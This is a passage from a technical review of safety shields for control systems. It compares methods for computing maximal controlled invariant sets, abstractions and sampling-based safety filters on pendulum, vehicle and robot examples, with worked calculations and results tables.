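They tested the method on an inverted pendulum, with a small rectangle of angles and speeds as the constraint set. They compared it with an older method that tries only a fixed number of controls:

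| Method | Share of the constraint set kept | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 97.9% | 0.54 s |
| Older method, 10 controls | 59.8% | 0.12 s |
| Older method, 1,000 controls | 97.9% | 0.59 s |

The constraint set is an outer bound on the maximal set, so the set in the first row contains at least 97.9% of the states a shield could allow. The maximal set also fills at least 97.9% of the rectangle, so a shield that uses the 59.8% set in the second row permits at most 61.1% of the safe states. An outer bound gives an upper limit on how much a shield forbids, and a larger controlled invariant set gives a lower limit.

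Searching the controls exhaustively is harder when a neural network is part of the physical model. Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, study systems that add a neural network's correction to a standard model. The control can be chosen freely, unlike in the neural-network loops discussed earlier. For each box of states, they bound every coordinate of the next state above and below by linear functions of the control $u$.

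Suppose these bounds are $u + 0.2$ and $u + 0.5$, the control $u$ lies in $[-1,1]$, and the next state must land in $[0,1]$. Whether a control meets this requirement can change only where one of the bounds crosses 0 or 1, which happens at $u = -0.5, -0.2, 0.5$ and $0.8$. These four points and the five intervals around them form nine pieces, and testing one control from each is enough. The tests show that any control from −0.2 to 0.5 works. With several controls, the pieces are regions cut out by flat surfaces. The algorithm sorts the boxes into certified, excluded and undecided, which gives both the inner and the outer bound. A graphics processor can test many boxes in parallel.

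### Two finite models of one system

*Abstractions* replace a continuous system with a finite one whose states are cells. A controller for the finite model usually works for the real system, but the real system may have a controller even when the finite model has none. Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems*, therefore build a pair of models. A controller for the upper model yields one for the real system, and if the lower model has no controller, neither does the real system.

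Their systems are *monotone*, meaning that larger states, controls and disturbances always lead to larger next states, as in many models of traffic. The requirement must also be easier for smaller states to satisfy, such as staying below a limit. For example, suppose a backlog of work grows by 50% each hour, after which a controller can remove up to 3.2 units, and the backlog must never exceed 10. At 6.4 units the controller can just hold the backlog steady, so the maximal set is every backlog up to 6.4.

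We divide the backlog into cells 1 unit wide. The upper model rounds each new backlog up to the top of its cell. A backlog of 6 becomes 5.8, which rounds up to 6, so every backlog up to 6 is certainly safe. The lower model rounds down. A backlog of 8 becomes 8.8, which rounds down to 8, while 9 becomes 10.3 and breaks the limit. Real backlogs are at least as large as the rounded-down ones, so every backlog from 9 upwards is certain to break the limit. The maximal limit therefore lies between 6 and 9, and with cells 0.1 wide it lies between 6.4 and 6.6. Saoud and colleagues prove that one can choose the cell size in advance to meet any desired error tolerance, and they build both models directly from sampled data.

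Data give less complete information about systems that are not monotone. In *Incremental Data-Driven Policy Synthesis via Game Abstractions*, Sağlam, Nazeri and colleagues (2025) assume a known range of random noise and a known limit on how far apart two states can end up, relative to how far apart they start. Suppose the limit is 1, the noise is at most 0.1, and a robot sampled 0.3 units from the current position moved to position 2. Without noise, a robot at the current position would move to between 1.6 and 2.4. Each new sample gives another interval that must contain this noise-free next position, so the bounds can only tighten.

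These bounds determine, for each cell and control, the cells that the robot might reach and the cells that it reaches with positive probability from every point in the starting cell. The two lists define a game between the controller and its environment. The set of states from which the controller wins, called the winning region, can only grow as data arrive. In a test with a robot that must keep returning to a goal while avoiding obstacles, data from five new rooms enlarged the winning region one room at a time. Each update took 12 to 19 seconds, compared with 79 to 173 seconds for solving the game from scratch.

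The winning region is only an inner bound, so a cell outside it may be dangerous or merely unexplored. An outer bound would require a second game that resolves every uncertainty in the controller's favour, as the lower model of Saoud and colleagues does.

### Comparing shields with the maximal set

For a linear system with two variables, software can compute the maximal set and compare shields with it directly. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (Leeman, Köhler and colleagues, 2022) does this for a double integrator with a disturbance. Its shield looks ahead ten steps. At each time step, it finds the control closest to the proposed one for which a backup plan exists. The plan must keep the system safe under every disturbance and end in a known invariant set.

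Earlier shields of this type used a fixed rule for correcting deviations from the backup plan. Leeman and colleagues optimise the rule together with the plan, which allows more plans to succeed. In their plot, the new shield's set is nearly as large as the maximal one and much larger than the older shield's, though they give no percentage. They also map, for each state, the largest change each shield makes to any proposed control, and the new shield changes controls less.

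The extra permissiveness takes more computation. The new shield needed 65.7 milliseconds per decision, and the older one needed 4.8. A third design needed only 0.03 because it computes a simple box of safe states in advance and then checks whether the next state will stay in it. Its backup rule lets the system leave the box if it is guaranteed to return within ten steps. The box together with the states visited on the way back is therefore controlled invariant, but the box alone need not be.

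### Limiting unneeded interventions by sampling

Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, measure interventions instead of sets. Their filter predicts the state a proposed action leads to and tries $N$ random control sequences from there. If at least one is safe, the filter allows the action and stores that sequence as a backup. Otherwise it overrides the action and follows the backup from the previous step. In the robot experiment, every sequence ends with the robot at rest, so a safe continuation always exists once the filter has allowed one action. Too few samples therefore cause unneeded interventions but not crashes.

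The scenario theorem implies that if more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the random sequences from a state are safe, and the filter tries enough of them, it intervenes there with probability at most $\beta$. For $\varepsilon = 10\%$ and $\beta = 10^{-16}$, the theorem's simple formula requires 757 sequences. Its exact form, which here reduces to $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \beta$ for $N$ sequences, shows that 350 are enough.

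Park and colleagues compared two ways of drawing the sequences for a robot moving among round obstacles. SV-MPC spreads them over several clusters, so some can pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, while CEM draws them from a single bell curve. The researchers fixed the robot's speed and heading, tested every position on a fine grid, and counted the positions where each filter intervened. At each of those positions, they drew 100,000 more sequences to see what share was safe.

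| Samples | Limit $\varepsilon$ | Interventions, SV-MPC | Interventions, CEM | Highest safe share, SV-MPC | Highest safe share, CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 379 | 20% | 4,717 | 5,794 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 757 | 10% | 4,672 | 5,730 | 0.39% | 0.36% |
| 7,569 | 1% | 4,549 | 5,601 | 0.084% | 0.043% |

The guarantee held throughout, but it ranks the two filters in the wrong order. CEM has the lower safe shares but intervenes about 23% more often. With 7,569 samples, it intervened at 1,052 more positions than SV-MPC, so there were at least 1,052 positions where CEM intervened although SV-MPC had found a safe sequence. At least 19% of CEM's interventions were therefore unnecessary. Taking 20 times as many samples reduced each filter's interventions by less than 4%.

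This is because $\varepsilon$ refers only to the sequences the filter samples. Suppose the only safe way round an obstacle is to the right, and every sample steers left. No sampled sequence is safe, so the guarantee holds, yet every intervention is unneeded. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their bound depends on the sampling distribution and "cannot serve as an absolute measure of filter restrictiveness". They plan to relate it to the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable. An outer bound on the safe states would show how many of SV-MPC's 4,549 interventions were necessary.

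A second experiment put a learned controller in charge of vehicles at a crossing without traffic lights, with 100 test cases for each number of vehicles. The filter prevented every collision:

| Vehicles | Cases with a collision, no filter | Cases with an intervention | Interventions without a collision to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 21 | 9 |
| 5 | 15 | 38 | 23 |

The last column is the difference between the previous two, since the filter must have intervened in every case where it prevented a collision. With five vehicles, about 60% of the cases where the filter intervened would have ended safely without it.

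### Permitted states, permitted actions and lost reward

A shield can permit a large set of states and still allow little freedom to act. One that always applies full brakes keeps the car safe wherever it starts in the maximal set, so it scores 100% on area while permitting only one action.

Even a shield that allows every action leading back into its set can restrict actions more than states. Suppose the shield with $v^2 \le 3.2d$ checks the car every half-second, and the driver can choose any acceleration from −2 to 2 m/s². At 4 metres from the wall, the shield permits speeds up to 3.58 m/s, which is 89% of the 4 m/s that the maximal set permits. A car moving at 3 m/s at that distance could safely accelerate at up to 0.28 m/s², but the shield makes it brake at 0.30 m/s² or harder, so it permits 75% of the safe range of accelerations. At the same distance and a speed of 1 m/s, the shield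 allows every acceleration the driver can choose.

How often the shield intervenes depends on which states the driver's plan passes through. A driver who plans to brake steadily at 1.8 m/s² would follow the curve $v^2 = 3.6d$, which lies entirely in the forbidden strip. That strip is only 10.6% of the safe area, but the shield overrides this plan from the start. The shield never intervenes if the driver brakes steadily at 1.5 m/s².

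A third quantity is the performance lost to the shield. Suppose the car starts at rest 5 metres from the wall and must stop at the wall as soon as possible. Without the shield, it accelerates at 2 m/s² for half the distance, then brakes at 2 m/s², and arrives after 3.16 seconds. With the shield, it must brake earlier and more gently, and takes 3.35 seconds, 6% longer.

We can use the outer bound to prove a limit on this loss without knowing how strong the real brakes are. A car with brakes of 2.4 m/s² can do everything that the real car can, and its best time is 3.03 seconds. No safe controller of the real car can be faster, so the shield adds at most 11% to the time. The same reasoning works for any task, but each task requires solving a new optimisation problem for the relaxed system.

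A shield that forbids only a few safe positions can still stop a robot from completing its task. For example, a round robot 0.7 metres across that can stop instantly might move between two square rooms with sides of 10 metres through a doorway 0.8 metres wide. A shield that keeps it an extra 0.1 metres from every wall still permits about 96% of the safe positions, but the robot can never change rooms. Park and colleagues saw a similar failure in their robot experiment, where the robot reached its goal with SV-MPC but got stuck among the obstacles with CEM. Neither their counts of interventions nor Leeman and colleagues' maps of changed controls measure how much less reward a shielded controller earns than the best safe one.
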